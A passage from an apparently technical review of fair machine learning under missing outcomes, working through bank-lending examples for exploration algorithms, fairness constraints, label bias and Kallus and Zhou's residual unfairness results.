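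They also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. For cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. They estimated that more records would not help, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead. In a third experiment, they predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the average squared error was 0.36 for women's books and 0.22 for men's. They then added reviews of women's books while keeping the number of reviews of men's books fixed. This closed the gap and then reversed it, with the error for women's books falling well below the error for men's.

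This analysis assumes that new records come from the same population as the old ones and that someone can obtain labels for them. A lender that waits for more data without exploring doesn't meet that assumption, because its new records cover only the kinds of applicant it already has records for. Extra records reduce variance across the whole group only if the lender explores.

### Choosing which group to sample

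In some settings an organisation can simply buy labels, for example by paying experts to classify medical images. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, developed a method for deciding which group to sample next. Their goal is minimax fairness, which means making the error of the worst-served group as small as possible. It works as follows:

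1. Draw two labelled people at random from each group. Put one in a shared training set and the other in a test set for that group.
2. Train a classifier on the shared training set.
3. If any group has fewer than t^ξ training records after t rounds, where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, sample that group next. With ξ = 0.5, every group must have at least 10 records after 100 rounds.
4. Otherwise, sample the group whose error could plausibly be highest.
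5. Draw two more people from the chosen group, add one to each set, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

For step 4, a simplified version of the method scores each group by

error on the group's test set + k/√N

where N is the number of records from the group and k controls how much uncertainty counts. Suppose k is 0.5, group A has an error of 15% on 400 records, and group B has an error of 12% on 25. The scores are 0.175 and 0.22, so the method samples group B despite its lower measured error. A method that looked only at measured errors would pick group A and might never discover that the estimate for group B was too low. In the researchers' synthetic tests, such a method often settled on the wrong mixture of groups.

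Under some technical assumptions, the gap between the method's worst-group error and the lowest achievable value shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels in the budget. One assumption is that adding records from a group always improves the classifier for that group. Shekhar and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general.

The benefit depended on which group was hardest to classify. In a test that predicted gender from photographs of faces, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14% of the images. Adaptive sampling did clearly better in that test than sampling groups equally or in their natural proportions. In census data, the hardest group was white men, who already made up 63% of the sample, and adaptive sampling did about as well as natural proportions. Every method ended with an accuracy of about 80.5% for the worst group, roughly the most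 that this type of model can achieve for white men. After that point, more records from white men added little. Shekhar and colleagues therefore added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a synthetic test, this raised the easier group's accuracy by four percentage points without lowering the harder group's.

The method samples people at random from a whole group, including those a classifier would reject. A lender using it would have to approve randomly chosen applicants from the group, and the method doesn't account for the resulting defaults.

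Fairness constraints also depend on having enough outcomes from each group. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, consider equalized odds. They prove that, with n training records, the measured gap differs from the true gap by at most about

C / (√n × smallest share)

where C depends on the required confidence, and the smallest share is the smallest fraction of the records that belongs to any one combination of group and outcome. In the bank's data, that combination is group B's defaulters, with 4 of the 680 records. The bound is too loose to use directly. With 10,000 records, a smallest share of 10% and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 2, although a gap can't exceed 1. Its value is in showing that a shortage in one small group can make the whole measurement unreliable.

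Their algorithm therefore uses half of its labels on cases where several plausible classifiers disagree, and the other half on equal numbers of cases from each group. It also trains under a slightly stricter tolerance than required. On six standard datasets, it kept the average TPR gap below the target of 0.10. Two earlier methods for choosing which cases to label left gaps of 0.30 and 0.33 on COMPAS data. In a synthetic test with very unequal groups, removing the equal sampling raised the gap from 0.095 to 0.123, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the results, so it is only weak evidence for equal sampling.

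### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

More labels do not help if they are wrong in the same way as the old ones. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and the quantity of interest that is more common in one group than another. They describe three causes:

- **The label records something else.** A US healthcare algorithm used patients' costs as a measure of their medical needs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less.
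- **The measurement is less accurate for one group.** Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.
- **People supply prejudiced labels.** Annotators are more likely to mark posts in African American English as offensive.

They then tested five ways of choosing which labels to acquire. In one experiment, income above $50,000 stood in for a quality such as skill. They simulated the "true" labels by changing randomly chosen women's labels from low to high until the share of high labels was the same for both sexes. Starting with ten recorded labels, they acquired more one at a time, up to 200, using a method that tries to reduce the TPR gap. Women began with the higher TPR when it was measured against the recorded labels, and the gap narrowed slightly. Against the simulated true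 labels, however, women began with the lower TPR and fell further behind. A method that samples more from whichever group appears disadvantaged in the recorded labels would have sampled more men.

They found a similar result with 1,471 Twitter posts. For each post, they recorded the label from the annotator with the largest disparity between dialects, and checked the classifier against more careful labels. As they bought more labels, the accuracy gap between dialects appeared to close, but it grew when measured against the careful labels. The sampling strategy that looked fairest on the recorded labels could be the least fair on the careful ones.

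Li and colleagues simulated the income example and deliberately chose the most biased annotators, so the experiments show that this can happen but not how often. The danger is probably smaller in lending than in criminal justice, because repayment is the outcome the lender cares about. COMPAS data record whether police rearrested someone, not whether the person committed another crime. An exploring policy trained on these data learns to predict rearrest, no matter how many people it releases.

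A fairness constraint can compensate for some errors in the bank's records that exploration can't fix. Suppose the bank explored until it knew the recorded repayment rate in every band, but its records wrongly listed 15% of group B's repayers as defaulters. The middle band's recorded rate would be 68%, just below the cutoff, and more loans wouldn't correct it. If these errors affect repayers at random, they leave the measured TPRs unchanged, as in Blum and Stangl's proof. A bank that had to match group A's TPR of 87% would therefore accept all of group B's high and middle bands and about 65% of its low band. All of these loans are profitable on average at the true repayment rates. The constraint works here only because the bank has already explored and recorded outcomes from every band.

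## The case for using both, and an algorithm that does

Keswani and colleagues divide applicants into two regions. The exploit region contains the kinds of applicant whose outcomes the lender has observed often enough to trust its model, and the explore region contains the rest. They argue for using both remedies because a constraint imposed in training covers only the exploit region.

### What each remedy adds

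In the bank example, the exploit region consists of group A's high and middle bands and group B's high band. The bank accepts everyone in it, so the acceptance rate inside the region is 100% for both groups, and a demographic parity constraint there changes nothing. Across all applicants, the rates are still 80% and 20%. (The constraint had more effect in the earlier sections because the bank measured acceptance rates over everyone who applied.)

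Exploration moves more kinds of applicant into the exploit region, so the constraint covers more people. But exploration alone does not make the groups' acceptance rates equal. Once the bank knows every band's true repayment rate, its most profitable rule accepts 80% of group A and all of group B. The table shows the final result of each approach, excluding the cost of exploring.

| Approach | Acceptance rates (A, B) | True TPR gap | Profit per round |
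| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither remedy | 80%, 20% | 64 points | 100 |
| Equal acceptance rates only | 60%, 60% | 4 points | 100 |
| Exploration only | 80%, 100% | 13 points | 109.6 |
| Both | 80%, 80% | 5 points | 108.8 |

With the constraint alone, the TPR gap is about as small as with both remedies, but partly because the bank turns away 160 people in group A. With both remedies, the bank lends to about 150 more people who would repay.

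Keswani and colleagues give two further reasons for combining the remedies. A lender's starting records may misrepresent a marginalised group even after reweighting, so training may still need a constraint. If the lender uses its current model to choose whom to explore, a model biased against a group will also reduce exploration of that group. They add that the people missing from the data are usually not a random subset of the population, since many belong to groups that have historically been denied opportunities. Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem requires the missing people to be a random subset.

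### One round of the algorithm

Their Algorithm 1 runs in rounds. A new batch of applicants arrives in each round, and the lender learns the outcomes of the people it accepts before the next batch. It starts with an old decision rule, f₀, along with its past records and the files of people it rejected. If loan officers made the past decisions, the lender can train f₀ to imitate them. Round t then goes as follows:

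1. Train a classifier, fₜ, on the exploit region. It maximises the lender's utility while keeping the false discovery rate below a limit, α_exploit, and accepting at least a minimum share of people. A lender that wants a fairness constraint adds it here.
2. Use fₜ to accept or reject the applicants in the exploit region.
3. Calculate how many exploratory acceptances the overall FDR limit, α, allows.
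4. Draw that many people at random from the explore region and accept them. A person's chance of being drawn is proportional to a sampling weight v(x, g), which must be above zero for every kind of applicant.
5. Observe the outcomes. Add v(x, g) to a running total for each kind of applicant in the explore region, and move any kind whose total exceeds a threshold τ into the exploit region, where it stays.

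Step 1 has to correct for past selection, because the lender has accepted some kinds of applicant far more often than others. It gives each combination of features, group and outcome in the exploit region the training weight

weight(x, g, y) ∝ (share of all applicants who are of kind x, g) × (share of that kind's known outcomes that equal y)

Group B's middle band makes up 8% of the bank's applicants. If 80% of its known outcomes are repayments, repayments from this band get a weight of 0.064 and defaults get 0.016, whether the bank has 60 records from the band or 600. This is equivalent to inverse propensity weighting, with the chance of acceptance for each kind of applicant estimated from the data. The paper's explanation and proofs use each kind's share of all applicants, as here, but its pseudocode describes this factor as the share of accepted applicants, which would bring back the effect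 of past selection.

The classifier does not use the outcomes of exploratory loans until that kind of applicant enters the exploit region. This temporarily wastes some information but simplifies the proofs. They can treat draws from the middle band as independent because the chance of drawing someone from that band can't depend on whether earlier borrowers from it repaid.

The running total in step 5 reflects how many outcomes the lender should expect to have. Suppose v is 0.1 for group B's middle band in every round and τ is 0.5. The band then enters the exploit region after six rounds, even if so few of its members applied that the lender has fewer records than expected.

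The pseudocode also has a gap at the start. The exploit region is empty in the first round, so the lender makes no ordinary acceptances. It makes no exploratory acceptances either, because the exploration budget is a fraction of the ordinary ones. Keswani and colleagues expect early decisions to resemble those of f₀, so in practice a lender would presumably start with an exploit region that covers the kinds of applicant it already has plenty of records for.

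### The exploration budget

Exploration is expensive in lending because loans granted at random default more often, as *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (2025) points out. Some methods incur this cost at the start. One by Bechavod and colleagues, as described by Keswani and colleagues, accepts everyone in the first few rounds and then trains on the results. Algorithm 1 instead explores a little in every round.

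Suppose the lender makes n ordinary acceptances, of which at most a share α_exploit default, and m exploratory ones. In the worst case, every exploratory loan defaults. The overall limit still holds if

α_exploit × n + m ≤ α × (n + m)

which rearranges to

m ≤ n × (α − α_exploit) / (1 − α)

With an overall limit of 0.15, an exploit limit of 0.075 and 1,000 ordinary acceptances, m can be at most 75/0.85, which rounds down to 88. If all 88 default, the lender has at most 75 + 88 = 163 defaults among 1,088 loans, which is just under 15%. The pseudocode also subtracts a small error allowance, ε, from α − α_exploit, which lowers the budget slightly.

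In the paper's main experiment, a repaid loan earns 200 and a default loses 500. At those values, 88 defaults cost 44,000, and the round would still earn 103,500. This safety slows exploration, because the budget assumes nobody in the explore region repays, though in the bank example half of the people in group A's low band and about three quarters of those in group B's lower two bands would repay.

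A lender can also change α_exploit over time. The experiments set it to 0.075 × t^0.2 in round t, so the exploration budget shrinks over time. For every 1,000 ordinary acceptances, the budget is about 88 in round 1, 37 in round 10 and 16 in round 20. It reaches zero in round 32 of 40.

The bank in the example couldn't use a limit of 0.15, because 15.3% of its current borrowers default. With an overall limit of 0.20 and an exploit limit of 0.16, it could make 34 exploratory loans alongside its 680 ordinary ones.

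### What the theorems guarantee

Keswani and colleagues prove three theorems about the algorithm. All three assume that the starting rule f₀ is feasible, meaning that its FDR is within the limit and it accepts at least some share λ of applicants. They also need a large number of applicants in each round:

n ≥ |D| × (a polynomial in 1/λ, 1/τ and 1/min{ε, α − ε}) × log(|D| / (σδ))

Here |D| is the size of the domain (roughly the number of different kinds of applicant), δ is the permitted chance of failure, and σ is the smallest sampling weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

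Theorem 4.1 says that the decisions in any given round stay within the overall FDR limit with high probability:

P(FDR in round t ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

This holds for any sampling weights above zero, so a lender can direct exploration towards a group without giving up the limit on its losses.

Theorem 4.2 says that the classifier keeps improving for each group. Let Uₜ(f, g) be the utility of classifier f for members of group g who are in the exploit region in round t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

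Uₜ(fₜ, g) ≥ Uₜ(fᵢ, g) − ε for every earlier classifier fᵢ

The theorem requires a model that can fit each group separately. It doesn't cover people in the explore region, and it doesn't guarantee that the gap between groups narrows, since both groups could gain while the gap grows.

Theorem 4.3 concerns the long run. Let f* be the classifier with the highest utility across all applicants among those with an FDR of at most α, and let U(f, g) be a classifier's utility over the whole of group g. If the lender sets α_exploit to α − ε, and f₀ meets that stricter limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

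U(fₜ, g) ≥ U(f*, g) − ε once t ≥ 1/σ(g)

where σ(g) is the smallest sampling weight of any kind of applicant in group g, divided by the sum of the weights over all kinds in both groups.

A group with larger weights reaches this point sooner. If the weights add up to 1, the running total for each kind of applicant in group g grows by at least σ(g) per round. After 1/σ(g) rounds, every total in the group has reached 1. Since τ is at most 1, the whole group is then in the exploit region. The bank has six kinds of applicant, three bands in each of two groups. With equal weights, σ(g) is 1/6 for both groups, and the theorem's bound is six rounds. If the bank makes group B's weights twice group A's, σ(B) rises to 2/9 and σ(A) falls to 1/9. The bound is then five rounds for group B and nine for group A.

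The speed of a group's guarantee depends on its least explored kind of applicant. A group could receive most of the exploration and still have a slow guarantee if the lender almost never samples one of its bands.

The theorems are more useful for showing what affects learning than for planning it. The proof of Theorem 4.1 gives an explicit requirement for the number of applicants:

n ≥ 12|D| / (τε³) × 1 / (α_explore × λ) × log(|D| / (δσ))

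where α_explore is the part of the FDR limit set aside for exploration. For the bank's six kinds of applicant, with equal sampling weights, τ = 0.5, ε = α_explore = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.68, this comes to more than 500 million applicants per round. The paper's largest experiment had about 6,000. Lenders can reduce the requirement by grouping applicants who have nearly the same outcomes, as the bank does with its score bands, but the example already includes that saving.

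The group-level results also have a gap. Algorithm 1 sets a single FDR limit for all applicants, but the proof of Theorem 4.2 assumes that each group's classifier is trained separately, with its own limit. Under a shared limit, the lender might drop some risky applicants in group A to make room for more profitable ones in group B, which would lower group A's utility. The proof of Theorem 4.3 takes a similar step. A version of that theorem for all applicants together avoids the problem, as would giving each group its own limit.

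The training problem in these proofs contains no fairness constraint. Theorem 4.1 would still hold if one were added, as long as some classifier could satisfy all the requirements at once. The other two theorems would no longer follow, because they compare fₜ with classifiers that the constraint might rule out. The proofs therefore support exploring under an FDR limit, while the case for adding a fairness constraint rests on the earlier arguments and on experiments.

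The theorems also assume that applicants in every round come from the same population, and that the lender records outcomes accurately before the next round. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that real loans take different lengths of time to repay and that records contain errors. They also note that the method protects only the groups a lender has defined.

### Choosing whom to explore

The simplest choice of sampling weight is uniform, which gives everyone in the explore region the same chance. Keswani and colleagues recommend it when the classifier is very inaccurate or biased in that region. Often, though, the classifier is of some use there. If borrowers with very high credit scores in group A nearly always repay, high scorers in group B probably do too, even if the lender has no records for them. The classifier-guided rule therefore uses

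v(x, g) ∝ β + (1 − β) × fₜ(x, g)

where fₜ is 1 for people the classifier would accept and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.2, someone the classifier would reject has a fifth of the chance of someone it would accept. With β = 0, that person would have no chance at all, and the theorems would no longer apply. The experiments do set β to zero, but they replace the 0 or 1 with the model's estimated probability of a good outcome, which is always above zero.

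This rule can pass the model's bias on to exploration. Suppose the explore region contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the model gives them average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Group B then gets 40/580, or 7%, of the exploratory acceptances, although it makes up 10% of the region.

The "fair" rule is meant to correct this. It multiplies the classifier-guided weight by the group's share of the explore region:

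v_fair(x, g) ∝ v(x, g) × P(group = g | explore region)

Keswani and colleagues say that this keeps each group's selection rate close to its share of the explore region, so a group with few known outcomes gets more exploration. But the formula doesn't have that effect, because it counts a group's size twice. A larger group already gets more of the draws because it has more people, and the formula also multiplies each person's weight by the group's share.

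Suppose the model gives all 1,000 people in the region the same probability. Each person in group A gets a weight of 0.9 and each person in group B gets 0.1. The totals are 900 × 0.9 = 810 and 100 × 0.1 = 10, so group B receives 10/820, or about 1.2%, of the exploration. Under uniform sampling, it would receive 10%. More generally, with two groups and equal average probabilities, a group that makes up a share s of the explore region receives

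s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

of the exploratory acceptances. The rule therefore favours a group only if it makes up more than half of the explore region. That could happen to a large group that the lender has mostly rejected, but a small minority would usually lose out.

This is unlikely to be a misprint, because the preprint and the published conference paper contain the same formula, and the appendix on implementation repeats it, changing only how the program calculates the classifier's part. The algorithm could achieve the stated aim simply by choosing a group with probability equal to its share of the explore region, then choosing a person within that group using the model's estimates. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this would raise group B's share from 7% back to 10%. The paper doesn't describe such a step, but the released code would show whether the program rescales the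 weights within groups.

If the program follows the formula as printed, the effect depends on the dataset. In the race experiment, 7% of the people were Black. If both groups had equal average probabilities and the explore region mirrored the population, the "fair" rule would give Black people about 0.6% of the exploration. Under the same assumptions, women, who make up 31% of the credit dataset, would get about 17%. In the gender experiment with income data, the groups were nearly equal in size, so the extra factor would hardly matter.

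Keswani and colleagues also suggest dividing by the group's share of all applicants, for lenders that want to explore equal numbers from each group:

v(x, g) ∝ 1 / P(group = g | all applicants)

A lender can multiply this by the classifier-guided weight if it trusts the model. The rule produces equal numbers only if the explore region has the same mix of groups as the applicant pool. Group B makes up 20% of the bank's applicants but half of its explore region, because the bank has rejected most of the group.

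The table compares the rules for a group that makes up 10% of both the explore region and the applicants, and for group B in the bank example. In both cases, the groups have the same average estimated probability.

| Sampling rule | Exploration given to a 10% group | Exploration given to the bank's group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 10% | 50% |
| Classifier-guided | 10% | 50% |
| "Fair", as printed | 1.2% | 50% |
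| Inverse to share of applicants | 50% | 80% |

With a budget of 34 exploratory loans, the inverse rule gives group B about 27 and the other rules give it 17. A lender who wants to explore equal numbers from each group in every case would divide by the group's share of the explore region instead. The inverse rules also help small groups under Theorem 4.3 because they raise σ(g), while the printed "fair" rule lowers it.

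### Using the files of rejected applicants

Algorithm 1 uses rejected applicants' files only to work out how common each kind of applicant is. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) makes more use of them. Its method, FairAll, builds on the exploring policies of Kilbertus and colleagues. Those policies use inverse propensity weights, which make learning unstable when some applicants have only a small chance of acceptance. The same applicant may therefore get different decisions in different rounds, or in two runs of the same program with different random starting values.

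FairAll works in two phases. It first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to summarise data. One network, the encoder, compresses a person's recorded features x into a short list of numbers z, and the other, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the features from z. Training a standard autoencoder of this kind maximises

average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

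The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution of summaries, q(z | x), differs from a simple reference distribution, p(z). Reconstruction doesn't require knowing whether someone repaid, so the bank could learn from all 1,000 applicants, not just its 680 borrowers. FairAll is designed to produce summaries that capture what matters for the decision without the influence of group membership. In the second phase, it learns a decision policy from these summaries and updates it as new outcomes arrive.

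This approach relies on a strong assumption about merit. In the example of university admissions, Rateike and colleagues assume that every group has the same distribution of true potential, which nobody can measure directly. Universities observe grades instead, which discrimination may distort. If the assumption is right, the best policy satisfies demographic parity, and differences between the groups' grades are errors to remove. If the groups differ in the outcome the decision-maker cares about, the method has the wrong target. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for every kind of outcome. It suits the bank example fairly well, since the two groups' repayment rates are almost equal.

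They also propose a measure of stability, temporal variance, which is essentially the standard deviation of a result across successive policies. If a lender's TPR gap alternates between 2 and 12 points, its average gap is 7 points and its temporal variance is 5. A lender with a constant gap of 7 points has the same average but a temporal variance of zero, so its gap will be the same whenever it stops training. In tests on synthetic data, FairAll converged to the best fair policy with low variance.

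The rejected applicants' files can't replace exploration, however. The bank can use them to see that group B's middle band resembles some of its existing borrowers, but not whether people in that band repay at the same rate. FairAll therefore gives everyone some chance of acceptance. Unlike Algorithm 1, it sets no limit on the false discovery rate, so a lender using it could lose a lot of money in the early rounds, before it has enough outcomes to learn a good policy.

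## Which missing outcomes a fairness constraint reveals

When a fairness constraint makes the bank accept more applicants from group B, the bank also gets new repayment records. Keswani and colleagues call this implicit exploration, but doubt that it yields enough data about minority groups. Whether the bank also needs deliberate exploration depends on which applicants the new records cover.

### How far demographic parity reaches

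Suppose a lender accepts anyone with an estimated repayment probability of at least 70%, then lowers group B's cutoff to 55% to satisfy a fairness constraint. It learns how often group B applicants with estimates between 55% and 70% repay, but nothing about those below 55%, even if its estimates for them are badly wrong. The lender adds people in order of estimated probability, so those it underestimates most tend to come last.

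Under demographic parity, the bank raises both groups' acceptance rates together for as long as the next applicants from the two groups are profitable in combination:

n(A) × [p(A) − c] + n(B) × [p(B) − c] > 0

Here n(g) is the size of group g, p(g) is the estimated repayment rate of the next people the bank would accept from it, and c is the break-even rate. Rearranging gives the lowest estimate at which the bank will still lend to group B:

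p(B) > c − [n(A) / n(B)] × [p(A) − c]

In the bank example, group A is four times as large as group B, and c is 70%. While the bank is still adding people from group A's high band, p(A) is 90% and the limit is −10%, so the bank would lend to group B even if it expected nobody in it to repay. Once the bank reaches group A's middle band, p(A) falls to 75% and the limit rises to 50%. The bank's estimate for group B's middle band (60%) is above this limit and its estimate for the low band (40%) is below it, so both acceptance rates stop rising at 60%.

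If the groups were equally large, the two limits would be 50% and 65%. The bank would accept half of each group under its current estimates, but if it estimated the middle band's repayment rate at 45%, it would accept only 20% and learn nothing new. Parity therefore tends to reveal more about a small minority than about a large group, because the bank would otherwise have to turn away many profitable applicants from the favoured group.

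After the first round, the bank learns nothing more if it estimates each band separately, as in the example. If its model connects the bands, the bank might conclude from its 20-percentage-point error on the middle band that it had underestimated group B in general. If it then raised its estimate for the low band by slightly more than half that amount, the estimate would pass 50%, and the bank would raise both acceptance rates to 80%. It would then lend to 40 people in the low band and discover that they repay at about 72%.

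This is the best case for relying on a constraint. The bank ends up with the same acceptance rates as it would with both remedies, without deliberately exploring. But this happens only if its model extrapolates in the right direction. If the middle band had repaid at 60%, as the bank expected, the bank would have had no reason to revise its estimate for the low band, however wrong that estimate was.

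### Meeting the constraint by accepting fewer people

A lender can also equalise acceptance rates by accepting fewer people from the favoured group. Suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity and keep its expected false discovery rate at or below 10%. Exactly 10% of people in the high bands default, and the bank expects 40% of group B's middle band to default, so it can't lend to anyone outside the high bands. It therefore accepts all 40 people in group B's high band, who make up 20% of that group, and matches that rate in group A by accepting 160 of the 400 people in its high band.

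Both acceptance rates are now 20%, and the true positive rates are nearly equal, at 23.2% for group A and 22.8% for group B. But the bank's profit has fallen from 100 to 40, it now rejects 480 people in group A whom it used to accept, and it has learned nothing about the rest of group B. A limit on losses and a parity constraint can each be reasonable, but together they can remove all the implicit exploration.

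*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a study of algorithmic hiring, reports a similar effect in simulations. When a bias factor made the two groups look very different, the best policy under demographic parity left some places unfilled. The employer's utility stopped rising once there were about six places to fill. An employer learns nothing about job performance from an unfilled place.

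Some constraints can even reduce the number of outcomes observed from a disadvantaged group. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) notes that equal opportunity can increase the selection of such a group, which can slow a separate exploration scheme, while requiring the same decision rule for every group can decrease the group's selection. This decrease could happen if the disadvantaged group's members repay loans more often than other applicants with the same score. A lender free to set separate cutoffs would give the disadvantaged group the lower one, and requiring a common cutoff would raise that group's cutoff.

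### Different constraints, the same missing band

The table shows results for the bank under several rules. In each case, the bank makes the decisions it estimates will be most profitable among those the rule allows. The true positive rates are the actual rates rather than the bank's estimates.

| Rule | Acceptance rates (A, B) | Group B bands with known outcomes | True TPRs (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
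| No constraint | 80%, 20% | High | 87%, 23% |
| Equal opportunity, known outcomes only | 80%, 20% | High | 87%, 23% |
| Demographic parity with a 10% FDR limit | 20%, 20% | High | 23%, 23% |
| Demographic parity | 60%, 60% | High, middle | 68%, 63% |
| Four-fifths rule | 75%, 60% | High, middle | 82%, 63% |
| Equal opportunity, with predicted outcomes | 65%, 60% | High, middle | 72%, 63% |
| Same decision for both groups in each band | 80%, 60% | High, middle | 87%, 63% |
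| Exploration, then no constraint | 80%, 100% | All | 87%, 100% |

Equal opportunity has an effect only if the bank fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, as Valdrighi and colleagues propose. The bank then sees a 56-point gap and closes it by accepting group B's middle band and accepting fewer people from group A.

The true gap is still 9 points, because the bank thinks only 40% of group B's low band would repay. When it discovers that the middle band repays at 80%, it concludes that it is now accepting a larger share of group B's repayers than group A's. It accepts more of group A to compensate, and the true gap widens to 12 points. Valdrighi and colleagues similarly warn that an algorithm can reduce the measured gap by exploiting errors in the predictions, without reducing the true gap.

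Four of the constraints reveal outcomes in the middle band and leave true gaps of 4 to 24 points. None of them reveals outcomes in the low band, where 72% of people would repay. The rule that combines parity with a 10% FDR limit leaves the smallest gap but reveals no missing outcomes. Exploration reveals all of them but, without a constraint, leaves a gap of 13 points.

### Equal rates in the records, unequal rates in the population

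In the bank example, a constraint fails partly because the bank's estimates are wrong. Kallus and Zhou show that a constraint on true positive rates can fail even when a lender has accurate estimates and has observed some outcomes for every kind of applicant.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay, 50 with high scores and 50 with low scores. In the past, a lender accepted everyone with a high score, half of group A's low scorers and a fifth of group B's. Its records therefore contain 75 repayers from group A and 60 from group B. The lender now adopts a rule that still accepts all high scorers and half of group A's low scorers, but none of group B's.

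| Group | Known repayers the new rule accepts | TPR in the records | True TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62.5 of 75 | 83% | 75% |
| B | 50 of 60 | 83% | 50% |

The rule satisfies equal opportunity in the records but leaves a true gap of 25 points, even though the two groups' repayers are identical. Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The lender used to lend to more of group A's low scorers, so low scorers make up a larger share of group A's records than of group B's. Rejecting group B's low scorers therefore looks less harmful than it is, because few of them appear in the records.

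The general result uses the residual unfairness formula from earlier. Let Δ(g, θ) be group g's true TPR minus its recorded TPR when the lender accepts everyone in the group who scores above θ. Kallus and Zhou give two main conditions under which the remaining gap disadvantages group B:

- **Strong condition:** Δ(A, θ) is never negative and Δ(B, θ) is never positive, whatever the cutoff, and at least one of them is sometimes different from zero. Then no rule with equal TPRs in the records disadvantages group A, and at least one disadvantages group B.
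- **Weak condition:** Δ(A, θ) is greater than Δ(B, θ′) for every pair of cutoffs θ and θ′ within some range. Then every rule with equal TPRs in the records disadvantages group B, provided both of its cutoffs are in that range.

The strong condition will rarely hold in lending. It requires group A's known repayers to have lower scores than its repayers overall, but a sensible lender prefers high scorers in every group. Kallus and Zhou developed the weak condition for this reason. It allows the records to overstate both groups' TPRs, as long as they overstate group B's by more. In the example, they overstate group A's by 8 points and group B's by 33.

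No gap remains if the past chance of acceptance depended only on group membership, because each group's known repayers are then a random sample of all its repayers, as in Blum and Stangl's theorem. The gap arises when past decisions also depended on other features in ways that differed between groups.

The inverse propensity weights described earlier also show the direction of the distortion without collecting new outcomes. If the known repayers whom the new rule rejects have a higher average weight than those it accepts, the true TPR is lower than the recorded one. In the example, group B's low scorers have a weight of 5 and its high scorers have a weight of 1.

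Kallus and Zhou illustrated the weak condition with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, split equally between two groups. The disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more late payments on average. The lender's scores were exactly right, and every applicant had some chance of having been accepted. But every rule that gave both groups the same recorded true positive rate (TPR), between 58% and 95%, put the disadvantaged group at a further disadvantage, which a better predictive model would not have reduced.

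Which group the remaining gap harms can depend on whose outcomes are missing. In a credit card dataset, Kallus and Zhou hid the outcomes of the lowest-income cardholders. Over a range of cutoffs, rules with equal recorded TPRs then disadvantaged younger people. When they instead hid the outcomes of those with the lowest income per dependent, similar rules disadvantaged older people. A lender therefore needs to know how its past decisions depended on people's features, not only which group it accepted less often.

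### The stop-and-frisk experiment

The paper's main test on real data is the stop-and-frisk experiment mentioned earlier. Police stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon was innocent. Its inputs included the precinct, the person's sex and about 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. They then adjusted the model to satisfy either equal opportunity or equalized odds in the records.

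To estimate the effect on the whole city, they compared each precinct's racial mix in the records with its mix in census data, then reweighted the records to match the census. The table shows the results.

| Group | Innocent people targeted (equal opportunity) | Innocent people targeted (equalized odds) | Weapon carriers missed (equalized odds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every group, in the records | 11% | 14% | 20% |
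| White, citywide | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Equalized odds narrowed the gap between groups in the share of innocent people targeted from 9 percentage points to 7. But the adjusted model missed 22% of white weapon carriers and only 12% of white Hispanic ones. Under both adjustments, innocent white people were the least likely to be targeted.

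The citywide figures depend on the assumption that people the police stopped resemble others of the same race in the same precinct. Kallus and Zhou also capped the weights at 10, which limits the influence of groups that rarely appear in a precinct's records. The experiment is good evidence that equal rates in police records don't guarantee equal rates in the city, but the size of each gap is less certain.

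### Whether earlier work shows that implicit exploration falls short

Kallus and Zhou fit each rule once, to a fixed set of records. They don't use the rule to make new decisions, collect the outcomes and retrain, so their results don't show whether implicit exploration would close the remaining gap, or how quickly.

Keswani and colleagues write that earlier work had noted that implicit exploration may be insufficient for minority groups. But the paper they cite, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), is about measuring disparities rather than correcting them. It covers data that lack group membership, not outcomes. US lenders aren't allowed to collect applicants' race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so auditors often guess it from surnames and addresses. The paper proves that such guesses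 generally can't determine the true disparity between groups, and shows how to calculate the range of possible values.

The conference version by Keswani and colleagues cites the same paper by its authors and year, so the preprint's citation isn't a numbering error. They may have meant Kallus and Zhou's paper on residual unfairness. Elsewhere, they cite it for the claim that constraints alone don't guarantee low disparity, which it does support.

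Kilbertus and colleagues' second proposition gives better support for the claim about implicit exploration. It is that a lender can't correct a wrongful rejection while it keeps rejecting everyone it rejected before. A lender that has reached parity has no further reason to accept new kinds of applicant unless its estimates change. The bank example shows that a lender can reach this point while most of the people it still rejects in a group would repay. The example proves only that implicit exploration can fall short, and a different model or different group sizes would change the result. Experiments are needed to find out how often it falls short in practice. In Keswani and colleagues' experiments, a constrained classifier that didn't deliberately explore gathered outcomes more slowly than their own algorithm.

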